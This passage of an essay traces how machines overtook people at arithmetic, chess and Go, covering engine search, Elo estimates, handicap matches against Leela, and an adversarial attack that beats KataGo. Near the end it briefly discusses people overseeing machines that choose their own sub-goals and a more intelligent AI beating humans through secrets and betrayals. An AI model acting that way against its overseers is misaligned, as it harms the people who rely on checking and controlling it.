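By about 1950, machines were doing more calculation than human computers. Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 the United States had a thousandth of a unit of machine computing power for each hour that people worked. By the middle of the century it had about one unit, as if every worker had a human computer as an assistant.

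After the Mathematical Tables Project lost its relief funding in 1943, it continued with war work and then with money from the navy, but by then automatic computers were beginning to take the lead. The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans* says that human computers disappeared quickly once electronic machines proved faster and, eventually, more reliable. The new machines still required the planners' skills. Blanch went to Los Angeles to lead the computing office of a mathematical institute, and *mathematics for the unemployed*, from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), traces the government laboratories that built two early electronic computers, SEAC and SWAC, back to the project. The workers who only added had no such advantage, and an MAA book review says that history has mostly forgotten them. Princeton University Press' *When Computers Were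 Human* says that the new machine replaced them and took the name "computer".

Exceptional mental calculators lost their commercial value earlier. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, mentions that "lightning calculators", people who could add up long columns very quickly, were highly valued in nineteenth-century offices. The adding machine gave any clerk much of that speed, so employers no longer needed the talent, though it was as rare as before. Daston observes that mental calculation has since almost disappeared as a common practice, even in classrooms, and that people hardly regard calculation as an intellectual activity any more. People who excel at it can still enter competitions.

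### What people kept

Unaided competition at arithmetic is over for good. Even ENIAC could add about 35,000 times as fast as Nordhaus's standard person, and no training could close a gap of that size. Human–machine teams did well for about sixty years, from the first successful adding machines to the 1940s, but only because the machines could not run by themselves. Once they could, a person inside the calculation merely slowed it down. (Human partners in chess teams later lost their role too, though for a different reason, since they had plenty of time to think.)

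People kept checking machines' arithmetic because it is unusually easy to check. Babbage pointed out that if the last number on a page of his machine's output matched one calculated beforehand, the whole page had to be correct, since each number depended on those before it. If the two disagreed, he would have the machine redo the page rather than look for the mistake. People could therefore rely on thousands of results after checking only a few.

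People also still chose what to calculate. The National Museum of the United States Army lists weather prediction, atomic energy, cosmic rays and wind tunnel design among the later uses of ENIAC, which the army retired in 1955. The army let universities use it free of charge. A 1949 report on the computers at Aberdeen, quoted by Bullynck, said that a machine "will not invent the sequence of operations necessary" and that a "problem preparer" had to devise the method. In Prony's office, this would be like replacing the seventy or eighty workers who added and subtracted with machines, while keeping the mathematicians and skilled calculators.

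The most reassuring part of this history is that people kept choosing the problems, but this may not carry over to systems that can also choose them. People kept that role because the machines could not do it. ENIAC could not have proposed a study of cosmic rays, so nobody had to decide whether to let it. A system that could choose the problem, find the method and do the arithmetic could replace Prony as well as his staff.

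People don't need to be cleverer than a machine to choose the broad aim of a project, since that choice depends partly on what they want. The army could have gone on wanting its shells to land in the right place whatever its computers were able to do. But most of the choices in a large project are about which smaller questions to pursue on the way to the aim, and those take skill. If a machine made them better and faster, anyone who insisted on approving each one would cause the same kind of delay as a clerk doing sums in the middle of an ENIAC run. Employers had no reason to accept that delay in arithmetic. They might have good reasons to accept it here, but they would have to do so deliberately, and they would have no equivalent of Babbage's last number for checking whether the machine had chosen well.

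## Chess and Go on equal terms

Chess was harder for machines than arithmetic. The method of differences produces each new entry in a table step by step, but nobody has a comparable rule for finding the best chess move, and there are far too many possible games to work through. Programs could play a complete game by the late 1950s, but they took about another half-century to overtake the best human players. They did not overtake the best players of the board game Go until 2017.

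### How engines and masters choose moves

An engine chooses a move by search and evaluation. It considers each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. It can follow very few of these to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. The simplest scoring rule counts pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Better rules also allow for things like an exposed king. The engine then works backwards, assuming each side will choose what is best for itself. If a move wins a rook against every reply except one, and that reply wins the engine's queen, the engine scores the move as the loss of a queen and plays something else.

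A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side lead to 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions. The engine can skip most of them. Once it finds a reply that wins the queen, for example, it can reject the move that allowed it without examining the other replies. If the engine examines the best moves first, this shortcut, called alpha–beta pruning, leaves about 2,450 positions to score and gives the same answer. Even then, looking one move deeper takes about six times as much work.

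Chess masters search far less than computers do. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked people to think aloud over chess positions and found that grandmasters did not look much further ahead than good club players, but considered better moves. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Years of play had taught him to recognize familiar groups of pieces, the chunks described earlier, and the moves that tend to suit them.

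Newer engines have something similar. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. A neural network takes in the position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search uses the probabilities to choose which moves to examine, and the estimate replaces the counting of pieces. The search adds one position to the tree at a time, and programmers call each such step a visit. KataGo trains by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the moves the search settled on and its estimates come closer to the actual result, which improves the next search. Even with no search, the strongest network of 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player.

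### Early predictions and Levy's bet

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. By 1968 no program was close, and that year David Levy, then the Scottish champion, bet the AI researcher John McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match in the next ten years. Others joined the bet, and the stakes rose to £1,250.

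Levy won his bet in 1978, when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, losing one game. Eleven years later, in 1989, Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat him 4–0. Simon and Newell's prediction came true about thirty years late.

### From Deep Blue to the last close matches

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game under tournament conditions, but Kasparov won the match. An improved version won the rematch in New York in May 1997. By IBM's estimate, Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about three. The two played at nearly the same level, so Kasparov's judgement about which positions to examine and how to evaluate them made up for a more than 60-million-fold difference in speed.

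| Year | Match | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 4 | 2 |
| 1997 | Kasparov – Deep Blue | 2½ | 3½ |
| 2002 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 4 | 4 |
| 2003 | Kasparov – Deep Junior | 3 | 3 |
| 2003 | Kasparov – X3D Fritz | 2 | 2 |
| 2005 | Adams – Hydra | ½ | 5½ |
| 2006 | Kramnik – Deep Fritz | 2 | 4 |

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. Its score of 3½ out of 6 converts to a lead of only 58 Elo points, and Kasparov would have won the match if one of his losses had been a win. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also notes that the win does not mean Deep Blue would have had the higher rating. Nobody found out which player was stronger, because IBM retired Deep Blue without another match.

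Over the next six years, the best players drew with programs that ran on far more ordinary computers. They had learned to avoid open, tactical positions and steer for blocked ones, where plans took more moves than the engine could search ahead. Kasparov won a game against X3D Fritz this way in 2003. The approach stopped being enough quite suddenly. In 2005 Michael Adams, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, drew one game against Hydra and lost five. Ruslan Ponomariov's win against Fritz in November of that year is often cited as the last human win against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later Vladimir Kramnik, the world champion, lost a match to Deep Fritz without winning a game, and leading players have had little reason since then to try again on equal terms.

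### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Computers took longer to beat the best humans at Go than at chess. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control the larger area. Go has more possible moves than chess, and no rule as simple as counting pieces gives a useful score. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* recalls that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who gave it an eleven-stone head start.

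AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, learned to evaluate positions from human games and then from games against itself. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, had learned chess from the rules alone and had beaten the engine Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins and 72 draws. After critics objected that the conditions did not suit Stockfish, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. AlphaZero examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish. Its search speed was closer to Kasparov's than Deep Blue's had been, though it still examined tens of thousands of positions per second to his three.

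The two approaches have since merged. Stockfish kept its fast search and in 2020 added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Stockfish's developers say its networks can now train on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

### How far ahead engines are now

The highest rating that any person has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen in May 2014. Against an engine with a rating of 3600, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of

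E = 1 / (1 + 10^((3600 − 2882)/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^1.795) ≈ 0.016

That is 1.6 points in 100 games, or about three draws and 97 losses. The best engines are rated above 3600. CCRL (2026), a volunteer testing group, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on its May 2026 blitz list for ordinary chess. Against that rating, Carlsen's expected score would fall to about half a point in 100 games.

These sums are less exact than they look, because Carlsen and Stockfish earned their ratings in separate pools. An engine's rating can change a lot from one pool to another. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start in shuffled order, and 3829 on a separate list for another shuffled version. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a clearer case from ordinary chess. Version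 13 of Stockfish was 631 points ahead of version 3 when the Stockfish team tested their own versions against each other, but 379 points ahead on a list that included many other engines.

The same article reports a match of 1,000 games between a recent Stockfish and Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s. The ratings differed by about 1,129 points, so the formula would give Rebel about one and a half points, or slightly more because it was running on a faster computer than the one on which it earned its rating. Rebel lost every game. One match can't show that the formula fails at large rating gaps, but the estimate of 1.6 points for Carlsen clearly needs wide margins of error. In Friedel's figures, mentioned earlier, weaker human players instead did slightly better than the formula predicts. The engine would still be stronger than Carlsen, and the uncertainty is only about whether he would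 be more likely to draw three games in a hundred or none.

### Half a century from beginner to champion

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to above the best human. In 1957, a program by Alex Bernstein had a rating of about 800. In 2006, the engine Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above Kasparov's 2851, the best human rating up to then. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same association's lists but concludes that programs passed the best human in 2005, with Shredder 9.

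The early part of this record is poorly sourced. The figure of 800 comes from a graph in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who does not appear to give a source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 as early as 1950. The end date is much better supported. It relies on comparing ratings from separate pools, but the matches of 2003 to 2006 point to the same two or three years.

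Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to progress from the level of human beginners to beating the best players. The first program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were probably better than beginners, though this relies on informed guesses because early programs seldom played in rated tournaments. Grace dates the end of the period to 2017 by an indirect argument. The version of AlphaGo that played Ke Jie in May played only three games against him, too few to prove it was the better player, but a new version in October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. The argument assumes that a program that beats AlphaGo will do at least as well as AlphaGo against any player AlphaGo can beat.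 This is usually true in Go, but the assumption later failed badly.

Chess engines passed the level of the world champion at roughly the speed at which they had approached it and left it. In Grace's data, the best engine's rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when it reached 3558. Many people had expected machines to pass through the human range more quickly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people exaggerate the distance between an ordinary person and Einstein, whose brains differ far less than those of a mouse and a chimpanzee. A machine that had climbed from mouse to chimpanzee might then pass through the whole human range almost overnight. Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, had found this convincing and thought that AlphaGo confirmed it, but he changed his mind about the facts after seeing Grace's data.

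So the human range may simply be wide. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives similar examples from elsewhere. Draughts programs, for instance, took about forty years to get from respectable amateur to world class. The paper suggests that people with similar brains can differ widely because harmful mutations keep arising, much as a machine with a broken part may work much worse than an intact one of the same design. Alexander accepted that this might explain why people differ, but he didn't think it explained why the differences should be large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

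Alexander considered whether chess is a special case. Human brains did not evolve for it, so a beginner may play almost as badly as the rules allow, while a master has found a way to use more of the brain. But self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers when he wrote, and brains did evolve for moving around among obstacles. He also considered that machines may spend decades far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, and only look human on average. Deep Blue's matches fit this description well, but he still found it odd that the average should so often fall within the human range. Though he found it hard to believe, he ended up taking seriously the idea that people are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among people is enormous.

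One reader replied that people stage contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance, so nobody organises a match in compiling spreadsheets. Arithmetic supports this objection. On Nordhaus's scale, a champion with an abacus was only about four and a half times as fast as an ordinary person with a pencil, while the median machine of the 1940s was over ninety times as powerful as the median machine of the previous four decades. AI Impacts itself warns that board games may have an unusually wide range of human skill.

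Calendar years are also a doubtful measure of width, because computers were improving fast. At the 45% a year that Nordhaus found, computing for the same money increases 80-million-fold in 49 years. But the programs of the time used that power inefficiently. *A closer look at chess scalings* tested Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, with less and less computing per move. It still played at about Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a good home computer from 1997. The engines of the day reached that level on home computers roughly ten years later.

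The article's figures also show roughly how much extra computing it takes to cross the human range when the method stays the same. With about 4,300 positions per move, Stockfish 8 had a rating of 1903, the level of a good club player. With 32 times as many, it reached 2977, above Carlsen's best. At Nordhaus's rate, computers improve 32-fold in about nine years. The test matched versions of a single engine against each other, which tends to exaggerate rating differences, so the true gain was probably smaller. Even so, much of the half-century seems to have been spent finding good methods, and once an engine had them, a fairly modest amount of extra computing took it from club level to above the world champion's level. The slow crossing in chess is therefore weak evidence that machines will be slow to cross the human range where good methods already exist.

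### The attack on Go programs

By 2022, strong Go players had been treating KataGo as an authority for three years. Wang and colleagues then trained a program that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games but lost to amateurs.

They did this by changing their program's training opponent. An ordinary Go program improves by playing copies of itself. Theirs played only against a fixed copy of KataGo, which it could consult without limit, and it learned only from its own moves. It first found a trick with the scoring rules that made KataGo pass too early and lose. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. After the researchers blocked the trick, the program found a much more serious weakness.

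*Adversarial policies in Go* describes the cyclic attack, in which the attacker forms a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. Even a novice can learn to rescue the ring in time, but KataGo does not. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring, often until one move before.

More search only partly protected KataGo. At 4,096 visits a move, where KataGo is already much stronger than any person, the attacker won 97% of games. At 10 million visits a move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

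Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur Go player, studied the program's games and then used the attack himself, without computer help during play. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, a handicap that would normally let a human professional expect to beat any opponent. He also beat Leela Zero, another program, and other people have used the attack against several more. This is the clearest exception to the rule that people no longer beat the best programs on equal terms.

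The attacker's success also contradicts the assumption behind Grace's date. Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so no single rating scale can rank them all consistently. A rating predicts results against the kinds of opponents a player has already faced, and KataGo had faced hardly any that played like the attacker.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with the ring in them. The original attacker was soon losing almost every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, its win rate rose to 47%.

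Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training and tried two others. In one, they alternated nine rounds of attack and defence so that KataGo would meet many versions of the trick. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault came from the type of neural network that Go programs had been using. They then trained a new attacker against each defence.

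| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and some attackers failed once KataGo searched more deeply. One attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But each program was still vulnerable to some form of the ring, and the variations that defeated it looked trivial to people. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture under the rules.

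They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program whose only opponent shares its blind spot never loses because of it. Defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. That leaves some hope of a complete defence, if someone finds a way to generate attacks with much less computing.

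The question seems unsettled in 2026. KataGo's training project released its first official version with transformer networks in July and began to use them for self-play in late August. In its announcements, the project describes the networks as stronger and more efficient but does not claim that they resist the ring. Tseng's experiment gives little reason to expect that a change of network will be enough. AI's lead over humans in ordinary play is undisputed. Before a match with KataGo in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He won the match 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

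### Who found the weakness

Pelrine's wins relied on a weakness that a machine had found. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the ring. Finding it took the equivalent of 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics chip. It also required a copy of KataGo that the machine could query without limit and that did not learn from its defeats. A person would have found it much harder to exploit an opponent that changed its play after every loss or whose network was inaccessible.

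Still, the machine that found the weakness was otherwise a worse Go player than KataGo, and its training used about 14% as much computing. Pelrine then understood the attack well enough to use it against programs the machine had never trained on. People did not find the attack by themselves, so this is weak evidence that they can compete unaided, but it is stronger evidence that they can check a system far better than they are, since they found a serious fault in one with the help of another machine that they could beat. However, the rules of Go settle who has won, so the attacker had a clear signal to train on and nobody had to judge whether KataGo's moves were mistakes.

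### What a match can measure

A match measures relative skill under fixed rules. In chess and ordinary Go the result is now very clear, but it shows very little about how close the winner is to perfect play. *Analysing KataGo (2024)* describes how researchers worked out the correct move in every position of awari, a much simpler board game. They found that the two top programs had chosen a correct move 82% and 87% of the time, although people had assumed that both were almost perfect.

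Nobody can do this for chess except in endings with very few pieces. Halving Stockfish 8's usual computing per move lowered its rating by only 14 points, which could mean that it was already close to perfect or, equally, that both copies were making the same mistakes. Go programs had also looked very strong against their own copies.

A rating also doesn't measure skill outside the game. Stockfish and its opponent can both see the whole board, and they take turns making one move at a time. Under those rules, a good player who starts with an extra rook may be able to beat Stockfish. In a business negotiation or a war, the stronger side may be able to move twice or change what counts as winning. It may also lose through bad luck, or because it lacks a fact that it couldn't have worked out by thinking.

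## Chess with a handicap for the machine

When games on equal terms are too one-sided to measure a gap in skill, a handicap match can show how large a head start makes up for it. Handicaps can also help estimate how much better than human forecasters it is possible to be, but chess already has a record of more than a million handicap games.

### An amateur against Stockfish

*When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment in which the author, whose strength was about 1100 on FIDE's scale, played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. Without a handicap, the amateur would be expected to score one point in about 1.3 million games under the Elo formula.

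| Missing from Stockfish's side | Amateur's result |
|---|---|
| Knight | lost every game |
| Rook | about 1 win in 50 |
| Two bishops | 2 wins in 4 |
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 |

The amateur avoided blunders and exchanged pieces at every chance. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen 30, so removing Stockfish's queen gives the amateur a 30% lead. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18. The lead grows to 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less than one would expect from its 5 points, because it starts in a corner and comes into play late. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead.

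A commenter on the post objected that engines like Stockfish do not train on games that start this way. A second problem is that an ordinary engine chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will always find the best reply. When the engine is a queen down, every move loses to the best reply, so it has little basis for choosing the one a person would find hardest to answer.

### How the Leela networks learn to play a piece down

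Volunteers working on the engine Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) have worked on both problems. They began with "contempt", a setting that makes the engine expect weaker replies. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play still got worse as more pieces were removed. Without a bishop, the network played as if the bishop were still there and neglected pawns it needed to guard.

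In the second half of 2024 the volunteers moved to networks trained for handicap games. Larry Kaufman and another developer explain the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Kaufman is a grandmaster who tunes the programs and runs them on his home computers. A Leela network plays between 100,000 and 500,000 games with a piece missing, against networks that learned to imitate people from human games. The two sides never swap colours, so the new network learns strong play for the side that is a piece down and human play for the other side, including the moves that people tend to miss.

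The search needed changing too. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that at queen odds, Leela played better as it looked at more positions, but only up to a point, after which it got worse. Suppose a trap has one good answer and several natural-looking bad ones, and the first ten visits to these replies include three to the good answer and seven to the bad ones. An ordinary search soon finds the good answer and gives it nearly all the later visits, so the trap looks worthless. Joshi's method freezes the split after a set number of visits, so seven-tenths of the later visits still go to the bad answers and the trap keeps its value. Leela's own moves still get the full benefit of the deeper search.

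Joshi tried both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Visits per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The change added about 150 Elo points against people online. But an engine that relies on its opponent's mistakes can blunder when the opponent doesn't make them. The developers now divide the visits between the two kinds of search.

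### The match record

Chess players write time limits as minutes for the whole game plus seconds added per move, so 3+2 gives each player three minutes plus two seconds for every move. Games with about one minute a side are called bullet, those with three to five minutes are blitz, and those with an hour or more are classical.

| Player | Missing from Leela's side | Time limit | Score, person–Leela |
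|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 3+2 and other fast limits | 7–3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | 3+2 | 2–8 |
| The same match | Knight | slower games | 2½–1½ |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Queen | bullet | drawn |
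| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| Jerusalem event, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, early 2026 | Queen, for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025), so their matches show what the new networks added. In the 3+2 games alone, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 against Leela with contempt, and nine months later Liang scored 2 out of 10 against a trained network. The difference is about 430 Elo points, though 16 games are too few for a precise estimate. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports the unofficial match with Lenderman and, for comparison, the results of an older engine, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 games in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

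Benjamin, who had advised IBM on Deep Blue, was the first grandmaster to play the new Leela at a classical time limit. He won two games, lost one and drew five, according to Kaufman's account, which Blass (2025) quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day the developers raised Leela's limit from 20,000 visits a move to 30,000, and it won one and drew four of the remaining five games. Kaufman acknowledged that this might be coincidence. Even at the higher limit, Leela spent only about a second and a half on each move.

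Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him more than it did. He had lost to Leela 14–2 with an extra knight, and with the rook he still lost by five points, even though he moved first in eight of the fourteen games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

For the 2026 challenge, Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela took more than 86% of the points in the first 300 games against such players, so Kaufman added a second per move. Titled players then played over 400 more games, and only Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2700, finished ahead. The next best score was 25–32. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, which is a lot to play in three minutes.

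Most of these reports come from the people who build and run the programs, but the games are public on the website Lichess, and The Spectator's *Man and machine* independently reported the 14–2 score. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, suspects that the larger online totals overstate Leela's strength, partly because people who start winning regularly stop playing or choose a harder handicap.

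### What an hour's thought is worth

The organisers of the event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 avoided that problem by fixing the field and the number of rounds, and they offered money for wins and draws so that people would play seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* lists 31 games at rook odds, of which Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Each human player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

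The average rating of the field was 2166, so Leela's performance rating was

2166 + 400 × log10(22/9) ≈ 2321

At 3+2, against grandmasters from the world's top 50 with an average rating of 2714, Leela had scored 44½ out of 59 at the same handicap:

2714 + 400 × log10(44.5/14.5) ≈ 2909

The developers round the difference to 600 points and take it as the value of the extra thinking time. The true value is probably somewhat less, because the two groups of opponents were very different. Leela tends to perform better against stronger players, because it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept and stronger ones decline. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2417, which narrows the difference to about 490 points, close to the 500 that people usually estimate for ordinary chess. Many of the untitled players there were teenagers, who often play better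 than their ratings.

The time control has a large effect. To play evenly against a machine that starts without a rook, a person needs a rating of about 2900 in blitz, higher than Carlsen's best classical rating, but only about 2400 in classical chess. Kaufman estimates in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) that tripling a person's time adds about 200 points. Nakamura's 2–14 loss corresponds to a deficit of 338 points, so by that estimate he would still be behind at 10+5. Kaufman thought such a match would at least be close, because Nakamura had resigned some games early.

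Extra time helps because it prevents mistakes, and a player with an extra rook who makes few enough mistakes cannot lose. According to Stockfish's analysis, nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90 to 92%.

### A rough price for a knight

From the Jerusalem games and earlier results, the developers estimate that a human needs a rating of about 2600 to play Leela evenly in a classical match at knight odds, and about 2400 at rook odds. The knight-odds estimate fits the match with Benjamin, who was rated 2473. Leela scored 3½ out of 8 against him, a performance rating of about 2430, and adding the 150 points from the later change to its search gives about 2580.

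To price the head start, one needs the rating of the engine with all its pieces. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700. Leela is a different engine, but the figure will do for a rough sum:

knight: 3700 − 2600 = 1,100 points

rook: 3700 − 2400 = 1,300 points

By the Elo formula, a player 1,100 points behind should expect to score about one point in 560 games. An extra knight raises that to one point in two games. These figures are uncertain because engine and human ratings are hard to compare, and because Leela's handicap programs move so quickly that a rating of 3700 may be too high for them. An error of a few hundred points would not be surprising.

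The value of a handicap also depends on the time control. In 3+2 blitz, the same rook is worth only about 800 points, because a grandmaster in a hurry often loses the advantage. A player gains more by moving from blitz to classical than by having Leela give up a rook instead of a knight.

The Elo value of a piece also depends on the player. Leela Chess Zero's 2024 guide to the handicaps counts each further point of material as roughly 70 Elo points, which would make a knight worth 210. That rule is meant for comparing handicaps, and it suggests that giving up the first piece weakens Leela far more than giving up the next. This is probably because strong players make better use of an extra piece. As the handicap grows, weaker players can match Leela, and they gain less from each further piece it gives up.

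Stockfish loses more strength than Leela from similar handicaps. The amateur scored evenly against Stockfish with two extra bishops, which makes the bishops worth about 2,450 rating points. Playing without two knights, Leela had a performance rating of 1743 in five classical games in Jerusalem, and the developers suspect that its true rating against experienced adults is nearer 2000. Two knights are therefore worth between 1,700 and 1,950 points against Leela. Two bishops are slightly more valuable than two knights, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference. The commenter who doubted the LessWrong experiment was right that Stockfish was a poor engine to test.

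### Could an engine win without its queen?

The chess engine Leela already wins at bullet without its queen, contrary to a claim Scott Alexander reported in 2026 that no engine could ever win at queen odds. Over about two and a half months from November 2024, it played 446 such games at one minute a side against people rated above 3000 for bullet on Lichess, which is close to the top of the human range. It won 338, drew 50 and lost 58, scoring 81% of the points. Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that the best score by anyone with at least ten such games was almost 35%.

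Blass reasonably objects that bullet is almost a different game from ordinary chess, since it rewards speed with the mouse. According to Kaufman, the best players finish ahead if they get an extra second per move, or two minutes instead of one.

The results at blitz are harder to dismiss. The Leela Chess Zero project reported that by December 2025 a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even at queen odds. *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black* describes a Dutch club team, most of them rated 2200 or higher, who took turns against LeelaQueenOdds at bullet and blitz. They expected to win easily but lost game after game.

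The claim is much easier to defend when the human has hours to think. Leela could only break even against players well below master level when it started without two knights, and a queen is a larger loss. Kaufman, who is 78, says he generally loses to the queen-odds program at blitz but generally beats it at slower speeds. A master with 90 minutes should still win comfortably. The word "ever" is harder to defend, because nobody knows how much better than Leela an engine could become at finding positions that people misjudge. But a player with an extra queen can beat any engine by playing well enough, so the engine can't win unless the human makes mistakes.

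### What a knight stands for

The handicap that people need against chess engines has grown quickly. In November 2020 Komodo beat Nakamura after starting without two pawns, and in 2025 Leela beat him after starting without a rook. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* predicted that Leela would perform at a rating between 2300 and 2500 at rook odds in rapid games, which last perhaps half an hour. Less than two years later it was performing in that range against people who had 90 minutes each. Much of the gain came from learning how people make mistakes. Joshi's search chooses an objectively bad move if a person is likely to answer it badly, so some of the skill that wins handicap games would be useless against a perfect opponent.

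A big enough lead still beats any amount of skill. A grandmaster would beat Leela if Leela had only a king and three pawns. Robert Miles had compared people fighting a much more intelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The LessWrong post countered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish. Leela's results show that the post overestimated what an amateur can do with an extra queen, but its general point holds.

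It is hard to say what would correspond to the queen outside chess, and the post's author accepts that the experiment tells us very little about this. In chess, both players can see the head start, and Leela cannot turn the opponent's pieces against them. Outside chess, secrets, inventions and betrayals favour the more intelligent side, though people might begin with every army and power station. Even in chess, the same rook is worth 800 points or 1,300 depending on how much time the players have. We therefore cannot use these games to work out how much a power station or a year's warning would be worth to people.

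## Working with machines and learning from them

A person who can no longer beat a machine may still be able to improve its decisions or learn from them. Chess players have tried both since the 1990s. Go players began learning from machines after AlphaGo, and researchers have tested human–machine teams on many other tasks.

### Chess with computers allowed

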